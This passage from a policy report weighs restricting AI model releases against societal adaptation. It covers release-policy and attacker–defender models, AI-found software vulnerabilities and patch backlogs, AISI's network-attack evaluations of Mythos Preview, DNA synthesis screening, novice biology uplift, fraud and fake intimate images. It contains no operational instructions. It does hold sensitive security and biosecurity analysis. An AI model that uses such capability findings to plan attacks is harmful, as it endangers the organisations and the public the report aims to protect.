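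As in the previous section's patching example, longer windows and faster deployment are complements until the window is as long as the average deployment, and substitutes after that. In the baseline, the average deployment takes 4.8 months, so a 1.72-year window is well past that point. In the slow case, it takes two years, so the two are complements for the whole first year, but this helps little because the window almost always fails.

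At Commey's baseline rate, the formula gives adversaries about a 35 percent chance of finding an equivalent within the 168-day window that Landolt and colleagues recommend. That rate is an assumption, and a measured performance gap between open and closed models doesn't show how long a particular attacker would take to obtain an equivalent and use it.

The formula describes a single representative deployment. It leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders, both of which would lower the chance of success. A programme that reaches only a few of the vulnerable organisations may succeed by this measure while leaving most people exposed.

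### Four release policies compared

Commey combines these delays with other drawbacks and benefits to compare four policies. Controlled access keeps the model hosted or otherwise restricted indefinitely. Defender-first access gives defenders the model before an open-weight release with safeguards. Safeguarded open release publishes the weights with safeguards immediately, since even removable safeguards may deter casual misuse. Minimally restricted release publishes the weights with few safeguards.

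The table gives each policy's welfare at the baseline and the share of 2,048 other input combinations for which that policy is the best of the four. Commey calls these combinations the reference design.

| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open release | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first access, then safeguarded open release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
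| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open release | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Defender-first access performs slightly better at the baseline, with a window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading this result as a recommendation because the window is so close to the model's two-year limit.

Commey chose a range for each of 13 inputs and spread the combinations evenly across those ranges. Each share is the fraction of combinations in which a given option is best. The 43.6 percent for safeguarded open release would be the chance that it is best only if all the combinations were equally likely. There is no evidence that they are, because the ranges illustrate competing effects and don't come from data.

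Controlled access is best for 7.7 percent of combinations when Commey narrows the ranges, and for 32.3 percent when Commey widens them. With the wider ranges, safeguarded open release is best for 33.4 percent. Someone could therefore choose ranges that show control is rarely justified, or ranges that show it often is.

How the best policy varies with the inputs is more informative than the overall shares. In the reference design, controlled access is best for 2.5 percent of input combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. When openness brings few other benefits, such as privacy and competition, control is best for 31.5 percent, compared with 6.5 percent when it brings many. The speed of sophisticated adversaries has a smaller effect, with control best for 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter and 12.9 percent in the fastest.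 Even a reliable estimate of which actors restriction delays would therefore not be enough to choose a policy.

The baseline also assumes that everyone can use an open release immediately. When Commey adds a delay before adversaries and defenders can use the model, immediate safeguarded release beats defender-first access only if defenders are quicker than adversaries. This condition is hard to meet in software security, because an attacker may need only one working exploit, while defenders have to get a patch onto many machines.

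### When attackers and defenders choose their effort

In the models described so far, a better defence doesn't change how much attackers invest. In two other papers from 2026, both attackers and defenders choose how much to invest. Neither paper is about release policy, but both have implications for it.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who each invest in AI. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's AI less effective, for instance by learning to evade detection. Because the second effect matters only if there is a defence to weaken, more investment in defence can raise the attacker's return to AI.

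If q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI, Bono's formula for the chance of a breach is, in simplified notation:

q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + kI))

Here h is the strength that AI adds to the attack, I is the defender's investment, and k is the effectiveness of that investment. The table uses illustrative values in which q₀ is 20 percent and attackers' AI raises h from 1 to 2 and cuts k from 1 to 0.25.

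| Defender's investment | Chance of breach without attackers' AI | Chance of breach with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 13.3 points |
| 1 | 11.1% | 28.6% | 17.5 points |
| 9 | 2.4% | 13.3% | 10.9 points |

The last column shows what attackers gain from AI, which is also what a restriction would prevent if it took AI away from them alone. Moderate investment in defence makes that restriction more valuable, so the two are complements at first. Heavy investment makes it less valuable. The initial complementarity depends on the assumption that attackers' AI wears down defences. If it only strengthened attacks and left k at 1, the first unit of investment would reduce the value of restriction to 8.9 points, and the two would be substitutes from the start.

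For any given level of attackers' AI, more investment in defence lowers the chance of a breach in every row. But a defender who ignores the attacker's response will overestimate how much it helps.

Bono also finds that the kind of defence matters. A security team that watches many systems may have less attention for each one. If warnings from one system don't help to protect the others, the attacker's relative advantage can grow with the number of systems, but this effect disappears if the warnings help fully. Bono argues, but does not formally prove for many defenders, that organisations will spend too much on private defences that push attackers towards other targets, and too little on sharing warnings.

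*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies how to defend AI systems against attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in a document. It first considers how long it takes to find and repair every weakness. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, each round of testing has at least a 10 percent chance of finding any given remaining attack, and repairs always work and last. Then 77 rounds are enough to be 95 percent sure that every attack has been found and repaired. For 1,000 possible attacks, 100 rounds are enough.

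Under these conditions, a temporary delay could give defenders enough time to finish. But if the system keeps gaining abilities that allow new attacks, no temporary delay could be long enough. Defenders may eventually deal with each attack but never reach a date when they have dealt with all of them.

Majumdar and Chavan then let the defender invest in finding weaknesses sooner and repairing a compromised system faster. The attacker sees these investments and decides how hard to search. If the defender finds weaknesses faster, the attacker may at first search harder to keep up, much as in Bono's model, but the chance of a compromise never rises. The attacker stops searching once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches vr/c, where v is the value of access to the attacker, r is the speed of its search per unit of effort, and c is the cost of that effort.

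This model could represent restriction as a lower r. The next table uses Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative values, with repair speed fixed at 1 and vr/c equal to 4, then adds a restriction that halves r.

| Defender's discovery rate | Attacker's effort, no restriction | Chance of compromise, no restriction | Chance with restriction | Prevented by restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
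| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 29% | 21 points |
| 2 | 0.83 | 29% | 0% | 29 points |
| 3 | 0.46 | 13% | 0% | 13 points |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Up to a discovery rate of 2, restriction and defence are complements because each makes attacks less worthwhile and together they can persuade the attacker to give up. If the attacker's effort stayed at 1 instead, the same restriction would prevent 17 points at a discovery rate of 1 but only 13 at a rate of 2. Above a rate of 2, restriction and defence are substitutes, and at a rate of 4 defence has completely replaced restriction.

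Defenders may have no reason to go as far as a rate of 4. Majumdar and Chavan find that deterring every attack is worth the money only when discovery or repair is cheap enough compared with the loss. In one of their examples, the defender invests in both discovery and repair and still accepts a one-in-three chance of compromise. Defenders may therefore choose not to pay for a defence that could replace restriction, even if it is technically possible.

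The restriction in this table also slows only the attacker. If it halved the defender's discovery rate as well, perhaps because both sides rely on the same AI model, the chance of compromise would not change in any row.

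## Whether software defences keep pace with AI-assisted attack

Adaptation can replace restriction only if defences are in place before attackers widely use a new capability. This depends partly on how quickly defenders can deploy them and on how many parties have to act. One competent team may be enough when a company can repair a product for all its users, but if thousands of hospitals each have to install the repair, some will be late.

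Unlike floods, attackers can seek out the least protected targets, such as machines that still run old software. Protecting 90 percent of machines may therefore prevent much less than 90 percent of the damage.

AI that helps attackers may also help defenders if they have access to it and the staff to use it. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, had to turn to an open-weight model because hosted ones refused to help. Whether the damage is reversible also matters, because a company can restore deleted files from a backup but nobody can make stolen medical records private again.

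### Investment on both sides

Better AI can strengthen attackers and defenders equally and still shift the balance between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, attackers often benefit at first and defenders later. In their example, half a wall along a border is of little use because invaders go through the gap, so completing it more than doubles its value.

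Their software model counts zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, independently and at random. The expected number of zero-days is:

A × (N − D)/N

If software has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 of them, the attacker can expect to have 9 zero-days, which are flaws the defender has not found. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50 flaws, then falls back to 9 if each finds 90. It rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and falls later because the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker finds.

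In this model, defence can replace restriction. A restriction that cuts the attacker's discoveries from 50 to 10 prevents 36 zero-days if the defender has found 10 flaws, 4 if the defender has found 90, and none if the defender has found them all.

However, in the model a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it. Suppose instead that the defender repairs only a share f of the flaws it finds. The attacker can then use A × (1 − fD/N) flaws. If f is below one half, this number keeps rising as both sides find more flaws, so further discovery never comes to favour the defender. Open-source maintainers have so far patched about 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them. If f stayed at that level, the attacker would have 88 usable flaws once both sides had found every flaw. The restriction would also remain nearly as effective, denying the attacker about 36 usable flaws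 even when the defender has found 90.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear. They expect automated discovery to favour defence decisively if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. They consider the short-term effect ambiguous.

### From discovery to installation

One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, an attacker could have used the flaw to create a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The library's developers have patched the flaw, but the patch is only part of the work needed to protect users.

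Somebody first has to confirm that a reported flaw is real. Anthropic sends many findings to one of six outside security firms, which reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. The software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to understand the report, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. By convention, the finder publishes the flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Companies that build the software into their products have to adopt the new version, and the owners of those products have to install it.

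Installing a patch is urgent because its release also reveals the flaw to attackers. Landolt and colleagues report that the time needed to turn a patch into a working exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

AI has made software vulnerabilities much cheaper to find, but checking and fixing them still takes a lot of human work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, estimate some of the costs from public figures. One search with Mythos Preview took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means between 24 and 48, each finding cost at most about $400 to $800. In an earlier search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 were genuine vulnerabilities. If an expert needed between half an hour and two hours to check each report, checking alone would add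 roughly $250 to $2,500 per genuine vulnerability. This checking cost is illustrative, not measured, and excludes writing, testing and shipping the patch.

### The precedent of fuzzers

Defenders have dealt with superhuman bug-finding tools before. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it fail. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that fuzzers and similar tools, which anyone could download, have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Even so, they became core defensive tools. Organisations that wanted secure software paid for much of the tools' development, and defenders had better access than outsiders to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore question whether language models, which build on these tools, call for extraordinary restrictions.

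Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful. Internet worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, caused billions of dollars of damage. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Browsers, operating systems and patching practices then improved without a general limit on access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan think government action to improve security might have reduced the harm in the meantime. The history suggests that defence can catch up without restriction, but that a great deal of damage can occur first.

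Fuzzers find inputs that crash a program, but Pesoli and colleagues explain that such an input is a long way from a reliable attack, and that turning one into the other used to take scarce expertise. Language models can do some of this work, most of which fuzzers left to people. In one Anthropic experiment, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 in total produced two crude browser exploits. The exploits worked only in a test environment with some security features removed, and Firefox's other protections would have stopped them.

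Investment in fuzzing also helped defenders use the new models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the browser's developers built their AI system on their existing fuzzing infrastructure. The models found serious flaws that fuzzers had missed for years. A project without that infrastructure, or the engineers to run it, would have found it harder to use Mythos Preview the same way.

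### What Mythos Preview can do

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested how well Claude Mythos Preview can attack computer systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

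AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model completed the company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in 3 of 10.

Neither simulation included defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The results therefore give more reason to worry about organisations with no security staff than about large technology companies.

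In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, keeping it from attackers achieved less than Anthropic thought.

### Flaws found and flaws patched

After a month, the partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 400 of these and another 1,600 less serious ones. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

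Progress in open-source software is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its own searches find. The table compares the latest totals with the numbers of reports and patches that Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
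| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch has doubled, but the backlog has roughly tripled. Between the two dates, the total rose by more than six reports for each new patch.

In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days. That explanation is weaker now, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those reports would still have no known patch more than five months later. Anthropic also wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but only 75 of the 530 it had reported had patches by then, so the average presumably covers the quickest repairs.

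Many of the findings in these totals may not need a patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put the patched share in May at less than one percent of everything found, a total that includes both confirmed and suspected flaws. The reports may also include false alarms, since 3,225 of the 5,087 went directly to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic may also miss some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them.

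Outside firms have confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) also gives reasons for caution about severity. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, compared Claude's and the maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. He also found that Anthropic's summary counted 421 patches while its detailed ledger showed 202, which may help explain why VulnCheck's later count was so low.

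Garrity found that 18 flaws already had patches when Anthropic reported them, so other people were probably finding some of the same flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps defenders because more of what attackers find is already known. But it also makes attackers more likely to find reported flaws that are still waiting for a patch.

### Is repair now the limit?

Anthropic's open-source figures support its view that checking and repairing flaws has become the bottleneck. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings. They had confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received 1,862 reports through this process. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many flaws it knows are real. Several maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to write patches.

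Pesoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, although they rely largely on the same figures from Anthropic and Mozilla. They add that much of the burden falls on open-source maintainers as unpaid work. Even a false report can take an expert a long time to rule out.

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows that an organisation with enough staff can repair software much faster than usual. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla released Firefox 150 two weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

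Companies using another Anthropic tool, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The limit therefore seems to be mainly who is available to make repairs, and money could ease it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic offered Glasswing members $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. Members can also use the credits to write patches, though not to pay volunteers for their time.

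Defenders also still need to find flaws. Mozilla says it has not yet found all those in Firefox. When Firefox 150 was released, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", as TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) reports. To win, Mozilla would have to keep finding flaws faster than its developers add them. It plans to have AI check each code change as developers submit it.

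### Evidence from real attacks

Attackers use few of the software flaws that exist, so a backlog of unpatched flaws doesn't translate directly into damage. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's finding that about 1 percent of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 had been used in a confirmed attack by the end of that year. Attackers often have easier ways in, such as stolen passwords. Verizon found that attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 20 percent of the breaches it studied. The security company Mandiant, which investigates a different group of incidents, put the share at 33 percent.

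Ordinary patching often comes too late for the flaws that attackers choose. VulnCheck identified 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of attack appeared in 2025. Of these, 29 percent were attacked on or before the day their public record appeared. A hospital that installed every patch within a week of publication would still have been exposed to those attacks.

These figures all describe 2025 or earlier, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether attacks have increased since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* reports a more indirect argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions but is weak evidence about smaller attacks or ones that victims haven't noticed.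 An open-weight model of similar ability would be a harder test, because OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5 and so can still refuse requests.

### Which systems can keep up

The next table applies the tests for keeping pace to three kinds of software. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above and on how these systems usually work.

| Test | Browser that updates itself | Open-source library used in many products | Old hospital or industrial system |
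|---|---|---|---|
| How fast can a repair reach users? | Quickly, once the developer releases it | Slowly, because each product needs its own update | Very slowly, or never if the manufacturer has stopped supporting it |
| Who has to act? | Mainly one developer | Maintainers, product makers and owners | Manufacturer and operator |
| Can attackers seek out the unprotected? | Yes, but fewer remain after each update | Yes | Yes |
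| Does AI help the defender? | Yes, with enough engineers | Yes, but it finds flaws faster than volunteers fix them | Partly, since the operator may be unable to repair what it finds |
| Is the damage reversible? | Partly | It depends on the product | Not if people are injured |

A browser is the best case for replacing restriction with adaptation. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, policy researchers Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think that a few weeks' lead time may have been enough for defenders of major software such as Firefox, and they cite this as a reason Mythos Preview was comparatively easy to deal with. Once most users have the repairs, delaying wider access to the model protects them much less. But even here, restriction gave Mozilla time to fix flaws before the model became widely available. Mozilla had already raised its monthly fixes to between 60 and 70 in February and March,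 before a much larger jump in April. Some users are also slow to update, so Mozilla normally keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after fixing it.

For open-source libraries, a longer restriction would achieve little without more people to make repairs. Since May, the number of patches has grown by about 23 a week. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years, even if no more reports arrived. Some reports in the backlog will need no patch, but no developer could realistically expect to keep a capability rare for close to that long. Paying maintainers and helping them check reports could make a delay of a few months much more useful.

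Hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies are even harder to protect. Kapoor and Narayanan expect many of them to be at real risk, although they give no figures. A hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner for an update, and a factory may depend on a controller whose manufacturer no longer exists. Anthropic's totals also don't cover what happens after a patch is released, and Anthropic warns that a release does not guarantee that many people have installed the patch. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it focused on power, water, healthcare and communications. These organisations can use the model to find their vulnerabilities, but someone still has to supply, test and install the repairs.

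These systems need defences that work even when a particular flaw has no patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second login check and detailed activity logs. Operators can also separate old equipment from the rest of the network. Firefox provides some evidence that this approach can work against AI. Mozilla had earlier changed the browser's design to block a family of escapes from the sandbox, the compartment that confines web pages. According to Mozilla's records, the models tried that route many times and failed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a change like this reduces the number of usable flaws without the need to find each one.

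Such changes take planning and money, and an operator can't make most of them in the few weeks that Firefox needed. Restriction can reduce the danger while that work goes on. But Anthropic has already released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, and other developers are close behind. Operators of the oldest systems may therefore have to prepare for attackers with similar tools before they can replace their equipment. They can prepare by keeping it off the internet and practising how to run essential services without it.

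## Whether defences keep pace in biology, fraud, synthetic images and persuasion

Once a developer has written a software fix, copying it to millions of machines costs almost nothing. Defences against other kinds of misuse often need factories, or depend on what banks, websites and ordinary people do. The tests for keeping pace are the same as for software, but the results differ greatly for biological attacks, fraudulent payments, fake intimate images and political arguments.

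### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

To make a biological weapon, a person would need materials and equipment as well as knowledge. They would also need practical skill, which people usually learn by watching and doing. An AI model can explain a laboratory procedure, but it can't carry it out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much this explanation helps. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The five tasks modelled the main steps of making a virus from its genetic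 sequence, using a virus common in research.

Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). AI made no detectable difference to this main result, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

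Their other results suggest that AI helped modestly. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell looks like.

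Hong and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a worst case. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and biology tools have improved since. But the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real novice would.

Developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would suggest. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. That is weaker than a finding that the models do help. The trial didn't test the newer models of 2026, so it can't settle how much they would help. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, published in June 2026, calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" but says there is a real possibility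 that knowledge barriers will erode.

Even a small effect matters when the harm is very large. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a novice starts an epidemic that kills a million people, an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, the expected loss would rise by 400 lives a year. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because the trial's estimate describes a laboratory task rather than a whole attack. Still, someone can accept that AI gives novices modest help and want to restrict it for this reason.

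### Screening DNA orders

Much of the defensive effort in biology goes into controlling materials, because knowledge is hard to withhold once capable models spread. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies, some of which compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. This screening counts as adaptation because it limits access to DNA rather than to AI. It is what *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls avoidance, because it denies would-be attackers a resource they need.

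*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the US think tank IFP, explains why synthetic DNA is an attractive point at which to intervene. IFP and its partners assessed more than 200 other points, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and a DNA order reveals more about the buyer's purpose than an order for a pipette does.

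Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so, and the count weights small and large companies equally. Companies that screen can also fail to act on what they find. In one test, nearly all the providers, including most of those in an industry group committed to screening, filled orders that should have prompted further checks. According to IFP, people disputed the methods of a 2025 study with similar findings, but several unpublished studies support the general conclusion.

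IFP's modelling also found that patchy screening achieves almost nothing, that the benefit rises quickly once 50 to 60 percent of providers screen, and that 80 percent is a reasonable target. A simpler calculation shows why. It assumes that a buyer chooses companies at random and that each company that screens stops a dangerous order 90 percent of the time.

| Share of companies that screen | Chance of stopping one order | Chance of stopping all of three orders |
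|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 37% |
| 100% | 90% | 73% |

The last column applies if a refused buyer can try another company, in which case low coverage is nearly useless. The middle column is more accurate if companies report suspicious orders and the police act on them, because one refusal may then end the attempt. Both columns assume that buyers can't tell which companies screen. If buyers can tell, screening may stop nobody until almost every company does it, so IFP opposes public lists of the companies that screen.

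IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2 percent of cars carried one. The comparison overstates the value of partial coverage, because a professional car thief has to avoid capture repeatedly, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Screening at IFP's target would reduce the value of restricting AI but not eliminate it. At 80 percent coverage, 28 percent of single orders still get through. A limit on AI that would prevent 100 units of expected harm without screening would prevent 28 with it, which could still be a great deal if the harm is a pandemic.

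### A slow defence to deploy

Nucleic acid screening software has existed since the mid-2000s. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the American effort to 2002, when scientists built a poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Government guidance was voluntary from 2010, and the government withdrew a later requirement tied to funding in mid-2025.

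NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a stronger policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must use government-verified screening and check their customers. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory will have to block unauthorised jobs. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, about 25 years after the poliovirus experiment, and still won't cover privately funded buyers. Two bills before Congress could close that gap.

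Without a general requirement, companies that screen bear costs that their competitors avoid. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack calls for a mandate for this reason. He heads a DNA synthesis company, so he has an interest in his rivals paying too, but IFP makes the same argument. AI may reduce the cost. IFP cites a study in which an AI-assisted customer check cost $1.18, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate.

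Screening rules in a few places could have a wide effect, because the United States, China and the European Union have about 70 percent of the companies that make gene-length DNA. The European Commission has proposed binding rules, New Zealand has a bill, and Britain's guidance remains voluntary. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American market-access rules may spread screening abroad as foreign companies try to keep their customers. IFP knows of a German company that adopted a better screening tool for this reason.

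AI also makes screening harder, because design tools can produce harmful sequences that don't resemble known ones. Major providers have updated their software in response, with mixed results in later tests. IFP considers this less urgent than incomplete coverage, because attackers can order from companies that don't screen at all.

### After an outbreak begins

Screening can't stop a pathogen that someone obtains in another way, but later defences can, and they also work against natural outbreaks. Disease surveillance detects outbreaks so that health authorities can respond. Masks and other protective equipment reduce the number of people each patient infects. Vaccines take longer to arrive, but they can protect people without keeping them apart.

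These measures depend on one another. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak four weeks earlier means finding it when there are one-sixteenth as many cases. That warning helps a hospital much more if it already has masks in stock than if it has to order them from abroad while every other hospital does the same.

Vaccines are the slowest part of defending against a biological attack. IFP describes the COVID-19 vaccine rollout as the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. AI might shorten the time needed to design the next vaccine, but regulators would still have to approve it, factories would have to make it and billions of people would have to accept it. IFP expects this to take years. If an attack came soon, it thinks the response would look much like the one in 2020, with lockdowns until vaccines arrived, and people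 would die in the meantime.

### Fraud

A typical fraud does far less harm than an epidemic, and attempts are constant. For most of them, criminals need only a model that writes or speaks convincingly, not a frontier model. As models become more fluent, teaching people to look for clumsy wording or an odd voice becomes less useful.

Defences that don't depend on recognising AI are the most likely to last. An employee who gets an urgent call from the finance director can hang up and ring the director's usual number, which defeats a cloned voice and a human impersonator equally well. An employer can require a second person to approve large transfers. A bank can hold an unusual payment for a day, or check the identity of whoever opened the receiving account.

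An employer could adopt a call-back rule within days, and a bank controls its own payment system. But telephone companies and websites also have to act, and criminals can move to the bank with the weakest checks. Some people will confirm a fraudulent payment even when the bank asks, because they believe the criminal.

The main burden of fraud checks falls on honest customers. Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's check catches every fraud but also delays 1 percent of honest payments. The bank then delays about 100 honest payments for each fraud it stops. If AI doubles the number of frauds, the ratio falls to about 50 to 1. A check that seemed too much trouble before may then become worthwhile, so banks have some reason to adapt as the threat grows.

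It is hard to say whether defences against fraud are keeping up. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI in scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. Even total losses would be an imperfect guide, because they reflect changes in AI, in the number of criminals and in the defences. A bank could learn more by delaying payments for a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups' losses after a few months. Fraud is frequent enough to make such a trial possible, whereas biological attacks are too rare.

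A refund can restore a victim's savings, although someone else then bears the loss and the thief may keep the money. It doesn't undo the distress or save a house purchase that fell through. Still, most of the damage is financial and can be repaid. Restriction would also prevent much legitimate use, because a model that couldn't write a plausible request for payment would be of little use in an office. The argument for limits is stronger for particular tools, such as those that clone a voice without the speaker's consent.

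### Fake intimate images

People can use AI to make sexual images of someone who never posed for them. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues cited these images as a harm that open-weight models had already caused. Bengio and colleagues describe this abuse, like fraud, as well documented but poorly measured.

Much of the response falls to websites, which can take an image down and try to block copies. Removal can be quick, but it comes after the initial harm, which occurs when someone makes or shares the image. Suppose 1,000 people would eventually see an image, half of them on the first day, half of the remainder on the second, and so on. A website that removes it after two days prevents only 250 people from seeing it. Removal within six hours would prevent about 840 from seeing it, but if the first people to see the image are the victim's classmates, much of the harm has already occurred. Anyone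 who saved a copy can also post it on another website, and the victim then has to find it and ask that website to remove it.

A ban on making or sharing such images works earlier, by deterring people. It probably has the most effect on someone the victim and the police can identify, such as a former partner, and the least on an anonymous stranger in another country. The number of images that websites remove can't show whether a ban or a removal duty is working, because it rises both when websites respond better and when people make more images. Surveys of how many people have been victims, and records of how long each image stayed online, would be more informative.

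Restriction can act before the harm occurs, and a hosted service that refuses to make sexual images of real people without their consent gives up almost nothing of value. By contrast, one that refuses to discuss viruses hinders students and doctors. But open-weight models that can make these images are already on people's computers, so limits on new services work mainly against people who would not go to the trouble of running an older model themselves. That may be a large group. Opportunistic misuse of this kind also favoured controlled access most strongly in Commey's model of release policies.

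### Persuasion

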